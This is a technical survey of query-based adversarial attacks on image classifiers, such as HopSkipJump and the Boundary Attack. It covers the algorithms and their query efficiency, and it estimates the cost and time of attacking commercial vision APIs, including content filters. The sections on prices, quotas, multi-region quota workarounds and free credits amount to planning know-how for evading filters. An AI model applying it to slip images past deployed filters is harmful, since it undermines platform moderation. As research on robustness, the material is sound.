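A test costs at most the number of images times the query budget per image times the price per query. About 100 random images are enough to measure a success rate to within ten percentage points. At Google's 2019 price, testing that many would cost up to $750 with a budget of 5,000 queries per image, and up to $30,000 with a budget of 200,000. Attacks that need few queries have therefore been tested on more images. The attack in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) uses 20 substitute networks to prepare its images. It changed Google's top label for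 91 of 100 random images with an average of 2.9 queries each, so the test would have cost less than 50 cents at the 2019 price.

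## What a query budget costs at current prices and quotas

Google charges $1.50 per thousand images for labels, the same as in 2019, and Amazon and Microsoft charge about a dollar. At these prices, an attack of 100,000 queries costs $100 to $150. Even the 1.2 million queries that the Boundary Attack averaged on ResNet-50 would cost less than $2,000. How long an attack takes depends mostly on whether it can send its queries in batches.

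### Prices and free allowances

None of the three companies dates its price list. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision 价格*, the Chinese edition of its list as it stood in September 2025, prices each kind of analysis separately, so a customer who orders two for one image normally pays for both. Labels are free for the first 1,000 images each month, then cost $1.50 per thousand up to five million and $1.00 per thousand after that. Explicit-content detection, however, is free for customers who also order labels. On its own it also costs $1.50 per thousand, so attacking Google's content filter costs about as much as attacking its labels.

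Amazon's discounts for large volumes are steeper. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, which describes an offer that began in July 2025, lists labels at $0.001 per image for the first million images in a month, $0.0008 for the next four million, $0.0006 for the next 30 million and $0.00025 beyond that.

The price for Microsoft's Azure, $1 per thousand transactions, comes from a 2026 guide by Eden AI, a vendor. The guide matches Google's price of $1.50 but lists Amazon's free allowance as 5,000 images a month, while AWS lists 1,000, so the Azure price is less certain than the other two. Microsoft counts each kind of analysis as one transaction and charges a separate rate after the first million in a month, according to its official price page, *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools*. That rate is presumably lower, so 1.2 million queries would cost at most $1,200.

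Free allowances cover small attacks and some large ones. AWS gives new customers up to $200 in credits, enough to label 200,000 images, and Microsoft offers $200 to spend within 30 days. At $1 per thousand queries, either credit would pay for an attack of 100,000 queries. Microsoft's price list for China, *Azure AI Services*, also includes a permanent free tier of 5,000 transactions a month. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports that free trials covered all its experiments on commercial services. Its iterative attacks needed fewer than 2,000 queries per image.

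### Quotas

Google Cloud allows 1,800 label detections per minute, or 30 per second, and counts every image separately. A customer can put up to 16 images into one request, but that doesn't raise the limit. Google's separate quota of 1,800 requests per minute would allow 28,800 images, but the label quota stops the customer at 1,800, which fit into 113 requests. Google also accepts batches of up to 2,000 images for background processing, but a random walk can't use them because it has only one image to send at a time.

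Amazon sets Rekognition's default quotas by account, region and type of analysis. *AWS Amazon Rekognition Service Limits*, a list on the independent training site AWS Fundamentals, gives quotas of 50 images per second for labels and 100 for detecting or comparing faces. According to AWS's undated *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas*, the label quota is 50 only in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, and 5 elsewhere.

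Azure's paid tier allows up to 20 transactions per second and its free tier 20 per minute, according to Microsoft's *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools API Frequently Asked Questions*, also undated. Each call can contain only one image.

### Cost and time for four budgets

The table gives the fee for each query budget and the shortest time in which an attacker can use it under the default quota. The last column gives the time for an attack that sends one query at a time and waits 0.3 seconds for each answer.

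| Queries | Google | Amazon | Azure | One query at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | free, 17 seconds | $0.50, 10 seconds | $0.50, 25 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| 10,000 | $13.50, 5.6 minutes | $10, 3.3 minutes | $10, 8.3 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 100,000 | $148.50, 56 minutes | $100, 33 minutes | $100, 83 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| 1,200,000 | $1,798.50, 11 hours | $1,160, 6.7 hours | up to $1,200, 17 hours | 4.2 days |

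The Google column excludes the 1,000 free images, and the other two columns show fees before any free allowances or credits. All the fees are for queries sent within one month. The Amazon times apply to the three regions with the higher quota. In a region with a quota of 5 per second, 100,000 queries take 5.6 hours and 1.2 million take 2.8 days.

These prices are for a given number of queries, and a successful attack can cost much more. *PuriDefense* (2024) describes running the Boundary Attack on Google's label detection with a photograph of a dog and a budget of 2,500 queries. The attack counted as successful if "dog" was missing from the top five labels, and the final picture looked almost the same as the original. At Google's price, such a run costs $3.75, or $2.25 after the free allowance.

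The paper shows only that one picture, but it also tests the attack on ResNet-50 with the same budget. At an L2 threshold of 5, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.5 to 64.9 percent, so the attack succeeded on about 15 percent of the images that the network had initially classified correctly. If Google's classifier were as hard to attack as ResNet-50, each success would cost about $25, including the cost of failed attempts.

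General multimodal models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, can also serve as classifiers. An unofficial online guide, fullstackcv's *Cloud Vision APIs*, puts their 2026 prices at roughly $0.005 to $0.02 per image for flagship models and $0.0005 to $0.002 for budget ones, so 100,000 queries would cost $500 to $2,000 or $50 to $200, respectively. The guide's prices for Google and Amazon match the official ones, but its figures for multimodal models are rough, and the fee also depends on the size of the image and the length of the answer. If a model sometimes gives different answers to the same image, an attacker may also have to pay to send some images more than once.

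### Why a random walk seldom reaches the quota

Because the Boundary Attack has to wait for each answer, its speed depends on how quickly the service responds, and the quota hardly matters.

The figure of 0.3 seconds comes from a 2018 attack on Clarifai's detector of sexual content. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, by Bhagoji, He and colleagues, reports about 200 queries per image in roughly a minute. The attack was score-based, but that shouldn't affect the waiting time, since the service does the same work whether or not the attacker reads the scores. The estimate is rough because it includes the attacker's own computing time and would be too low if some of the queries overlapped. At one second per answer, the slowest that Brunner reported, 100,000 queries take 28 hours and 1.2 million take two weeks.

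At 0.3 seconds per answer, a random walk sends 200 queries per minute, which is a ninth of Google's quota, a sixth of Azure's and a fifteenth of Amazon's higher quota. Reaching Google's quota would require each answer within 33 milliseconds, which leaves little time to send an image over the internet and classify it.

An attack that can have several queries in progress at once is faster:

queries per second = queries in progress / seconds per answer.

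With answers after 0.3 seconds, it takes only nine queries in progress to use up Google's quota, and 15 to use up Amazon's.

HopSkipJump can send together the 100 or so test images it uses for each estimate. Google's quota lets them through in 3.3 seconds, compared with 30 seconds if they are sent one after another. The rest of the attack includes searches in which each query depends on the previous answer, so those queries must be sent one at a time. If each round has 100 independent queries and 20 sequential ones, a round takes about 9 seconds, and 100,000 queries take a little over two hours. This is about twice the minimum that the quota allows and a quarter of the time a random walk needs.

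An attack that needs more queries can finish sooner if it can send many of them at once. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needs a median of 2.7 million queries, but it can send about 2,500 of them together at each step. At Google's quota it would take about 25 hours, compared with four days for the random walk, though it would cost about $4,050 rather than $1,800. These figures don't show which method is better, because one attack is targeted and the other is untargeted.

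Even a random walk can save time by using extra queries. The program could send four proposals at once from the same starting point and keep one that succeeds. If a quarter of proposals succeed, at least one of the four does so 68 percent of the time, so the walk moves 2.7 times as fast. It also needs 46 percent more queries, because some answers go unused. The run of 1.2 million queries would then take about a day and a half instead of four days, and Google's fee would rise from $1,800 to about $2,600.

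### Do quotas make large attacks impractical?

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that quotas make large attacks on commercial face recognition slow and expensive, and gives this as a reason to develop attacks that need few queries. It cites a default of 10 transactions per second for Azure's paid face service and about 3 per second for the commercial plans of Face++. The paper's own attack, which designs a patterned patch to wear on the forehead, took about 10,000 queries to the face-recognition network ArcFace.

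Their figures support the weaker conclusion that the queries take an inconvenient amount of time. At 10 queries per second, 10,000 queries take 17 minutes, and at 3 per second they take just under an hour. Kaznacheev and colleagues put the time for tens of thousands of queries at minutes or hours. An attacker who wants to get one particular picture past a classifier can probably wait a few hours. Even the Face++ quota makes little difference to a random walk, since it would lengthen 1.2 million queries from 4.2 days to 4.6.

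Customers can also get more than the default quotas. Google Cloud applies them to each project separately, so use in one project doesn't reduce what is available in another. Google also reviews requests for increases, which must include a justification. Microsoft raises Azure's limit to 50 per second or more on request and asks for a brief business reason. AWS Fundamentals lists 96 quotas for Rekognition, 91 of them adjustable, and reports that most increases are granted within a few hours.

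Amazon explains how to exceed a regional quota without requesting an increase. In *Improve scalability for Amazon Rekognition stateless APIs using multiple regions*, two AWS engineers split calls between Northern Virginia and Oregon, which doubles the theoretical limit from 50 to 100 calls per second. In their load test, the number of simultaneous calls that completed without errors rose from 70 to 145. They intend the method for customers with sudden traffic peaks, such as the organisers of a large event.

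Quotas are a weak defence because of their purpose, which Google describes as sharing capacity fairly and reducing spikes in use. A daily limit that stopped an attacker from sending 100,000 images would also stop any business from sorting that many photographs.

Quotas hold back an attacker who won't pay. Azure's free tier allows one query every three seconds and 5,000 a month, so using up the monthly allowance takes more than four hours. An attack of 10,000 queries would run into a second month, and one of 100,000 would take 20 months. Limits also matter more when the attacker can't buy access to the classifier and has to go through a website or an app, which may allow far fewer attempts and may suspend the account.

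Many websites use a provider's standard model to filter what their users upload, and anyone can open an account with the same provider. Bhagoji and colleagues describe how an attacker can use such an account to prepare a picture, at the list price and within the ordinary quota, before uploading it to the website. This works only if the website uses the same model and doesn't alter the picture before classifying it.

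### One image or a thousand

At $1.50 per thousand queries, attacking a single image with 100,000 queries would cost a modest $150. A researcher who wants to know how often the attack succeeds has to test it on many images, and a test on 1,000 images would take 100 million queries and cost $150,000.

The bill for 100 million queries depends on how quickly the researcher sends them. At Google's default quota, they would take 39 days and cost about $105,000, because most would fall into the cheaper band above five million a month. Sending no more than five million a month would take 20 months and cost the full $150,000. Amazon's discounts make a much larger difference. At 50 queries per second, the same number would take 23 days and cost $38,450 if all were sent within one calendar month.

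With this many images, the quota limits the speed even for a random walk. Walks for different images are independent, so the researcher can run many at once, and nine are enough to reach Google's quota. Running them one after another would take 347 days.

Papers also usually compare a new attack with several older ones, and each method needs its own queries. Comparing five methods would cost about $500,000 at Google, even with the discount.

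*Triangle Attack* (2021) compared label-only attacks on a Tencent service, using only 20 random ImageNet images and at most 1,000 queries per image because of the high cost of commercial interfaces. This was a small budget, since the maximum of 20,000 queries per attack would cost $30 at Google's price. With 20 images, a measured success rate of 50 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of 27 to 73 percent.

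*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) also limited its test to 50 images because of Google's charges. The attack uses the scores that Google returns and tries to remove the top three labels from the list.

*Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports an attack on Google Cloud Vision that used substitute networks and took an average of 500 queries, at a cost of about $0.60 per picture. The task, taken from Ilyas and colleagues' demonstration, was to get a picture of skiers labeled as a dog. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the same attack would cost $0.75 per picture, and a test on 1,000 images would cost $750 if the average held for other pictures.

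The results of such tests can quickly go out of date, because providers keep changing their classifiers. By 2019 the picture that Ilyas and colleagues had used to fool Google no longer worked, and the efficiency of the newer attack differed greatly between January and May of that year. Providers also retire services. Microsoft set retirement dates of September 13, 2026 for versions 1.0 to 3.1 of its Computer Vision interface and September 25, 2028 for the whole Image Analysis service. After the 2028 date, calls to Image Analysis will fail, so nobody will be able to repeat an attack on it.

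## HopSkipJump and its successors: fewer queries for the same distance

The Boundary Attack discards every proposed image that gets the correct label, even though that label shows that the last random direction led back across the boundary. HopSkipJump, which Chen and colleagues released in 2019, uses both accepted and rejected images to estimate which way the boundary faces. On ImageNet it reached the same distance as the Boundary Attack with about a fifth of the queries. Most of the larger reductions in queries since then rely on prior knowledge of the classifier or of images in general.

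### From labels to a direction

HopSkipJump works in rounds. Each round starts from an image that lies almost exactly on the boundary and has a wrong label.

1. The program makes B copies of the image, adds a tiny change in a random direction to each and queries them all. Let u₁ to u_B be the directions, each of length one. For each copy the program notes φ = +1 if the label is still wrong and φ = −1 if the correct label has come back.

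2. It averages the directions, each multiplied by its φ:

   v = (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B) / B.

Before averaging, the attack reverses any direction that led back to the correct label, so every term points at least slightly into the region with the wrong label.

3. It moves the image along v by D/√t, where D is the current distance from the original and t is the number of the round. If this brings back the correct label, it halves the step until the label is wrong.

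4. It returns to the boundary by a binary search on the line between the new image and the original.

The number of copies, B, is 100 in the first round and grows with √t. The changes in step 1 are only D/d long, because the average is reliable only very close to the boundary. The binary search has to be just as precise, and takes about 26 queries for an ImageNet picture. If the image still ends up slightly off the boundary, one of the two answers becomes more common, and the program corrects for this by subtracting the mean of all the φ values from each one. Step 3 takes two queries per round. In total, 5,000 queries are enough for about 16 rounds, and nine tenths of them go into the averages.

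### How accurate the average is

Suppose again that the boundary is flat, so that a random direction of length one has a component of z/√d along its normal, with z drawn from the standard normal distribution. Multiplying by φ makes the component positive, and the mean of |z| is √(2/π), or 0.80. The B components therefore add up to about 0.80 · B/√d. Apart from this, the directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so their sum has a length of only about √B. Dividing the component by the length gives the cosine of the angle between the average and the normal:

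cosine ≈ √(2B/(πd)), for B well below d.

With 100 labels and d = 150,528, the cosine is 0.021, ten times the typical 0.002 for a single random direction. The average is still almost perpendicular to the normal, at an angle of 88.8 degrees. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact formula for a closely related estimate that uses perpendicular directions. For large d, that formula agrees with the one used here. By the paper's formula, a cosine of 0.5 would take about 59,000 labels.

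### A better constant, the same dependence on image size

A direction ten times as good sounds like a large gain, but it costs a hundred queries. To compare it with the random walk, let h again be the shortest distance from the original to a flat boundary. If D is much larger than h and the program takes the best possible step along the average, the new distance D′ satisfies

1/D′² ≈ 1/D² + cosine²/h² = 1/D² + 2B/(π · h² · d).

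The gain per round is proportional to B, the number of labels in the round, so each label adds about 0.64/(h² · d) to 1/D² regardless of B. The random walk adds at most 0.17/(h² · d) per query. On a flat boundary, HopSkipJump therefore needs about a quarter as many queries as the random walk, but both attacks need twice as many when d doubles and h stays the same, so the averaging improves only the constant factor.

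Chen and colleagues write that, with their settings, the number of queries grows logarithmically with dimension. This is true of the binary search, which takes about 18 queries for an image with 3,072 values and 26 for one with 150,528. It can't be true of the whole attack if the boundary is flat, because the number of labels needed for a given cosine is proportional to the dimension. The paper itself suggests that the query budget depends on image size, since the attack had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

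### The measured gain

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and with Opt, which looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest and measures the distance in each direction by binary search. They used 100 ImageNet pictures and 1,000 from each of three sets of smaller images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 and 100 categories). Each cell gives the median L2 distances for HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack and Opt, in that order. The attacks are untargeted unless the row is labelled as targeted.

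| Images and network | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 2.46 / 6.14 / 6.79 | 1.67 / 5.45 / 3.76 | 1.48 / 1.50 / 2.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.56 / 2.78 / 2.07 | 0.21 / 2.34 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.27 / 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.48 / 2.57 / 1.78 | 0.18 / 2.12 / 0.67 | 0.12 / 0.21 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.20 / 1.34 / 1.20 | 0.08 / 1.12 / 0.41 | 0.06 / 0.10 / 0.14 |
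| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.25 / 1.47 / 1.22 | 0.11 / 1.23 / 0.34 | 0.08 / 0.12 / 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 9.75 / 36.86 / 33.60 | 2.30 / 31.95 / 13.91 | 0.84 / 2.71 / 5.26 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, targeted | 71.99 / 87.49 / 84.38 | 38.79 / 82.91 / 71.83 | 10.95 / 40.92 / 53.78 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump needed an estimated 4,200 queries to match the median distance that the Boundary Attack reached with 20,000, a 4.8-fold reduction. The estimate is interpolated from HopSkipJump's medians at 1,000 and 5,000 queries. In the targeted test, the reduction was 4.6-fold. Both results are consistent with the flat-boundary estimate, which predicts a factor of about four against a perfectly tuned random walk and up to ten against the Boundary Attack's actual one.

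The smaller CIFAR images can be used to test whether HopSkipJump changed how the query count depends on d. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, 49 times fewer than an ImageNet image, so if the dependence had changed, HopSkipJump's advantage would be very different on the two datasets. The same interpolation gives factors between 4.7 and 6 on the four CIFAR networks, practically the same as on ImageNet.

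The estimate predicts the distances themselves less accurately. If the shortest distance is 0.12, which is the Boundary Attack's final median on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump could at best reach 0.41 after 20,000 queries, and the random walk 0.81. The measured medians are two to three times as large. Neither program uses the best step sizes, and the boundary is probably not flat at the distances where the attacks start.

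For L-infinity distance the gap is wider. HopSkipJump reached a median of 0.017 on ImageNet after 5,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 0.030 after 20,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Boundary Attack was designed to reduce only the L2 distance.

### Attacks from 2020 to 2025

Sign-OPT, from 2020, needs fewer queries than Opt. Opt runs a binary search for every direction it tries, while Sign-OPT uses one query to check whether the boundary is nearer or farther in a slightly changed direction. It typically does this for 200 directions and adds them up, each with a plus or minus sign depending on the result, as *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* describes. The estimate is therefore much like HopSkipJump's and has the same cosine with the true gradient.

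SurFree, by Maho and colleagues, tries one direction after another instead of estimating the gradient. It uses the geometry of the decision boundary to decide how far to move in each.

CGBA (2023) estimates the normal to the decision boundary, then searches along a semicircle whose ends are the original and the current image. No point on the semicircle is farther from the original than the current image is, so the search can't increase the distance, even where the boundary curves sharply. If the boundary is flat, the semicircle also passes through the nearest boundary point in its plane.

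Prior-OPT, by Ma and colleagues, adds the gradient of a substitute network to Sign-OPT's random directions. In December 2025, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* added momentum. Its attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a running record of earlier steps and estimates the gradient at the point they lead toward. The paper also tests PARS-OPT, which uses substitute networks, and ARS-OPT-S, which searches a smaller space.

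The table lists the mean L2 distances from that paper for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Inception-v4 is a convolutional network, like ResNet, and Swin is a transformer, a newer design. CGBA-H is a variant of CGBA.

| Attack | What it adds | Inception-v4, 2,000 / 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 / 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | nothing | 44.53 / 11.65 | 45.86 / 10.64 |
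| Sign-OPT | nothing | 48.23 / 8.79 | 53.40 / 9.90 |
| SurFree | nothing | 38.48 / 13.82 | 34.28 / 13.06 |
| ARS-OPT | nothing | 46.60 / 9.30 | 41.91 / 7.21 |
| CGBA-H | smaller space | 15.12 / 4.10 | 29.24 / 7.81 |
| ARS-OPT-S | smaller space | 25.02 / 3.92 | 23.04 / 3.99 |
| Prior-OPT | two substitutes | 13.42 / 3.12 | 17.98 / 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT | two substitutes | 9.91 / 3.05 | 12.73 / 3.23 |

The attacks in the first four rows search the full image space without a substitute model, and six years of work on them brought only modest gains. After 10,000 queries, the best of them produces an image 25 percent closer to the original than HopSkipJump's on Inception-v4 and 32 percent closer on Swin. SurFree is ahead of HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries but behind it after 10,000. PARS-OPT, by contrast, gets closer on Inception-v4 in 2,000 queries than HopSkipJump does in 10,000.

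Momentum helped most in targeted attacks on Swin, where ARS-OPT reached a mean distance of 6.96 after 20,000 queries, compared with 12.75 for HopSkipJump and 19.95 for Sign-OPT. The paper proves that the remaining error falls as the inverse square of the number of steps, faster than the paper's bound for Sign-OPT. But the proof assumes an idealised version of the attack and a smooth, convex problem. In the untargeted test on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT.

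RayS (2020) is missing from the table because it reduces the L-infinity distance. It changes every pixel value by the same amount, so it only has to decide which values go up and which go down. It starts with all values going up, reverses large blocks, then smaller and smaller ones, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. Coarse blocks can be enough because, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, an attack can succeed on more than 70 percent of images with the right direction for only the 20 to 30 percent of values that matter most. In a targeted test on CIFAR-10 in *GuidedRay*, RayS succeeded on 14.1 percent of images within 1,000 queries, and HopSkipJump on 8.7 percent. On ImageNet, RayS didn't succeed on any image within 5,000 queries. It was built for untargeted attacks, and its starting direction doesn't depend on the target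 category.

### Searching fewer dimensions

If the number of queries is proportional to d, an attacker can save queries by searching a space with fewer dimensions. Suppose the random directions come from a space of m dimensions, and a share ρ of the normal's squared length lies within it. On a flat boundary, the squared distance after a given number of queries then falls by a factor of

ρ · d/m.

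A space chosen at random has ρ = m/d, so the factor is one and the attacker gains nothing. The saving comes entirely from knowing where the normal is likely to lie. For image classifiers, a space of smooth, low-frequency patterns is a good guess.

ARS-OPT-S draws its directions from a grid of 56 by 56 pixels (9,408 values) and stretches them to full size. On Inception-v4, where d is 268,203, the mean distance after 10,000 queries fell from 9.30 to 3.92. The squared distance therefore fell by a factor of 5.6, which matches the formula if ρ is 0.2. On Swin, where d is 150,528, the squared distance fell by a factor of 3.3, which also implies a ρ of 0.2. This suggests that coarse patterns contain about a fifth of what the attacker is looking for, though the agreement may be partly luck, since the formula describes a simpler attack and a flat boundary.

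A smaller space also limits how close the attack can get. On a flat boundary, the nearest boundary point within the space is 1/√ρ times as far away as the true nearest point, or 2.2 times when ρ is 0.2. The method therefore helps most when the attacker can accept a fairly large distance.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that where the network behaves linearly, the smallest successful perturbation lies in a space with no more dimensions than there are categories, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. An attacker who knew this space could reduce the number of queries by a factor of 150. But the space depends on the network's gradients at the particular image, which a label-only attacker can't see, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with a reference network and a separate collection of images. They then restrict existing attacks, including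 HopSkipJump, to the approximated space.

### What a substitute is worth

The cosine formula also gives the value of a substitute in queries. If the substitute's gradient has a cosine of α with the true one, it is as accurate as an average over

α² · πd/2 labels.

For an ImageNet picture and a cosine of only 0.1, this is about 2,400 labels. Prior-OPT uses some queries to decide how much weight to give the gradient. Ma and colleagues show that for large d a single substitute improves the estimate if its cosine α is above roughly √(2/(πd)), which is 0.002 for an ImageNet picture. A random direction typically has a cosine of this size, so almost any related network should help a little.

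A substitute network helps more when it resembles the target. Against ResNet-101, adding ResNet-50 as a substitute reduced the mean distance after 10,000 queries from 4.75 to 2.16. Against Swin, the same substitute barely reduced the distance, from 9.90 to 9.63. Adding ConViT, which is a transformer like Swin, reduced it to 4.90, and using five substitutes reduced it to 2.58. An attacker on a commercial service usually doesn't know the network's design, and so can't choose substitutes as well.

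The advantage can also disappear in a long attack. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with two substitutes was well ahead of Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries (42.6 compared with 65.2) but behind after 20,000 (18.0 compared with 16.3).

### Comparisons from 2026

The 2025 and 2026 comparisons described here all include HopSkipJump, but none includes the original Boundary Attack. In May 2026, Khine, Li and colleagues tested a new attack, LGC, on 200 ImageNet pictures per network (*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*). LGC compresses each picture with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. It then runs CGBA's search on the compressed version and adds the resulting difference to the original picture. The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks after 1,000 and 10,000 queries. ViT is another transformer.

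| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 23.9 / 3.4 | 7.9 / 1.9 | 24.3 / 3.7 |
| Sign-OPT | 34.9 / 3.1 | 15.5 / 1.5 | 40.5 / 3.4 |
| CGBA | 19.9 / 5.3 | 9.0 / 1.4 | 10.1 / 1.4 |
| LGC | 4.5 / 1.8 | 9.1 / 2.5 | 8.9 / 2.9 |

On ResNet-50, LGC got closer in 1,000 queries than HopSkipJump did in 5,000, but on VGG-16 HopSkipJump got closer than LGC at every query budget. LGC's progress also slowed early, as expected in a restricted space. On ResNet-50, its median distance fell only from 2.0 to 1.8 between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, while HopSkipJump's fell from 5.8 to 3.4. No attack was best on all three networks, so a reduction in queries measured on one network is a poor predictor of the reduction on an unknown commercial classifier.

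*GuidedRay*, from September 2026, has the most recent comparison, testing targeted attacks under the L-infinity distance on 1,000 images per dataset. Its attack finds a better starting direction for RayS's search. It takes a genuine picture of the desired category, rotates, crops or recolours it, and uses one query to check whether the direction toward the altered picture leads to that category. On ImageNet it succeeded on 20 percent of images after 641 queries and on 30 percent after 1,647. HopSkipJump needed 1,557 and 4,043 queries to reach the same rates, about two and a half times as many. Using 30 example pictures instead of one raised the new attack's success rate after 5,000 queries from 40 to 77 percent.

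These counts are low partly because the threshold on ImageNet is 0.2, which allows every pixel value to change by up to 51 of the 255 brightness steps, while many papers allow only eight. In Chen and colleagues' targeted test on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median L-infinity distance was 0.219 after 5,000 queries and 0.091 after 20,000. Half of the attacks would therefore meet a threshold of 0.2 soon after 5,000 queries, but 20,000 would be far too few for half to meet a threshold of eight steps.

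The threshold can matter more than the attack. Several papers count an untargeted attack as successful at an L2 distance of √(0.001 · d), which is 12.3 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. In Chen and colleagues' data, HopSkipJump's median distance was below this after 1,000 queries, while reaching a threshold of 1 would have taken about 16,000. Loosening the threshold from 1 to 12.3 therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of at least 16, compared with a factor of five from replacing the random walk with HopSkipJump.

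Adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, can cancel out all of these reductions in queries by moving the boundary farther from most images. *GuidedRay* reports that on CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, this training reduced HopSkipJump's targeted success rate from 51.8 to 1.2 percent and the new attack's from 81.0 to 5.7 percent.

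## Why query counts from different papers do not agree

Published query counts for the Boundary Attack range from about 4,000 to 1.2 million. Of the five in the table, four come from untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 networks with ImageNet photographs. The other, "over 100,000", comes from a remark in a paper's introduction.

| Queries | Source | Statistic | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200,000 | Brendel and colleagues | mean of 20 images | about 0.12, at convergence |
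| over 100,000 | Debenedetti and colleagues, introduction | not stated | "small" |
| 14,217 | *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* | mean of 1,000 images | 6.98 |
| 4,555 | Debenedetti and colleagues, experiment | median of 500 images | 10 |
| 4,020 | *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* | median of successful runs | 12.3 |

Most of the range in query counts comes from the distance at which queries are counted. An L2 distance of 10 is about 80 times the distance at convergence, or 6.6 brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly. The example image that Brendel and colleagues published fell below 10 between 1,229 and 1,828 queries, so the original paper also contains a count below 2,000. That count is less than half the 2023 median, but single images vary widely.

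Debenedetti and colleagues say the original attack needed "over 100,000" queries to find small perturbations reliably. On the example image, 100,000 queries would correspond to a distance of about 0.6, a sixteenth of the threshold of 10 in their own experiment. They also say later attacks cut the number of queries by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but at their threshold they measured only a 2.6-fold reduction. The reduction is larger at smaller distances, but the thousandfold figure probably compares counts at two different distances.

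### Two papers at the same distance

Some query counts still disagree when the threshold is the same. The table compares the 2023 totals at an L2 distance of 10 with estimates from Chen and colleagues' 2019 test, which also used ResNet-50. The estimates for the Boundary Attack and Opt are rough because they are interpolated between the medians at 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

| Attack | Debenedetti and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, estimated |
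|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 1,000 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | not tested |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 9,600 |
| Opt | 9,731 | 8,000 |

The figures for HopSkipJump and Opt differ by less than a factor of two between the papers. Those for the Boundary Attack differ by slightly more, enough to swap its place with Opt. Interpolation can't fully explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues measured a median distance of 32 after 5,000 queries, while the 2023 median was already below 10 after the same number of queries.

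The starting point may be part of the explanation. Debenedetti and colleagues describe the Boundary Attack as starting from a natural photograph of another category, while the original paper starts untargeted attacks from noise. The low-frequency study, whose count is close to theirs, ran a ten-step binary search between the noise and the original image before the walk began. Chen and colleagues' curve falls steeply after 5,000 queries, so a delay of a few thousand queries changes the distance considerably.

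### L2 against L-infinity

The 2023 comparison also gives totals for an L-infinity threshold of 8/255, where HopSkipJump used 3,591 queries and RayS used 328. Comparing that RayS total with HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries at the L2 threshold does not show that RayS is five times as efficient, because the two thresholds accept different images.

Neither the L2 threshold nor the L-infinity threshold is stricter for all images. If RayS changes every value in an image by 8/255, the image is at an L2 distance of about 12.2 and would fail the L2 test. If an image is at an L2 distance of 10 and its changes follow a normal distribution, a typical change is 6.6 brightness steps, but the largest of the 150,528 changes is about 30, so it would fail the L-infinity test by a wide margin.

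HopSkipJump can minimise either distance and is the only attack in both tests. It needed twice as many queries to reach the L-infinity threshold as to reach the other one, but a looser L-infinity threshold could reverse that. In these data, RayS can be compared fairly only with HopSkipJump's 3,591 queries, and RayS needed one-eleventh as many.

### Image size, target and starting image

The same L2 distance also allows a larger change per value in a smaller image. A distance of 10, spread evenly, is 4.9 brightness steps per value at 299 by 299 pixels, 6.6 at 224 by 224, and 46 on the small CIFAR images, where it would be plainly visible. *Guessing Smart* uses a threshold of 25.89 at 299 by 299, derived from an L-infinity distance of 0.05. This allows 13 steps per value, about twice as many as the 2023 comparison.

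Even so, the plain Boundary Attack brought only 33 percent of the images within that threshold in 15,000 queries, because the attack was targeted, whereas the 2023 median of 4,555 queries is for untargeted attacks. The query count also depends on the network, as Khine and colleagues showed by testing three networks.

For a targeted attack, the researcher also has to choose a starting image from the target class. *Guessing Smart* searched ImageNet's validation set for the target-class image closest to the original. This search needs no queries, but it gives the attack a head start that an attacker with only one image of that class would not have. The paper found the original Boundary Attack more effective than earlier studies had, and suggests that the starting images or the settings may be the reason.

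Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, studied this effect on CIFAR-10. They call a pair of original and starting images a hard case if an attack can't get within a chosen distance of the original in a chosen number of queries, for instance an L2 distance of 0.9 in 50,000 queries. In one hard case, the attacks had to make the classifier label a picture of a car as a dog. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT got no closer with 100,000 queries than with 50,000.

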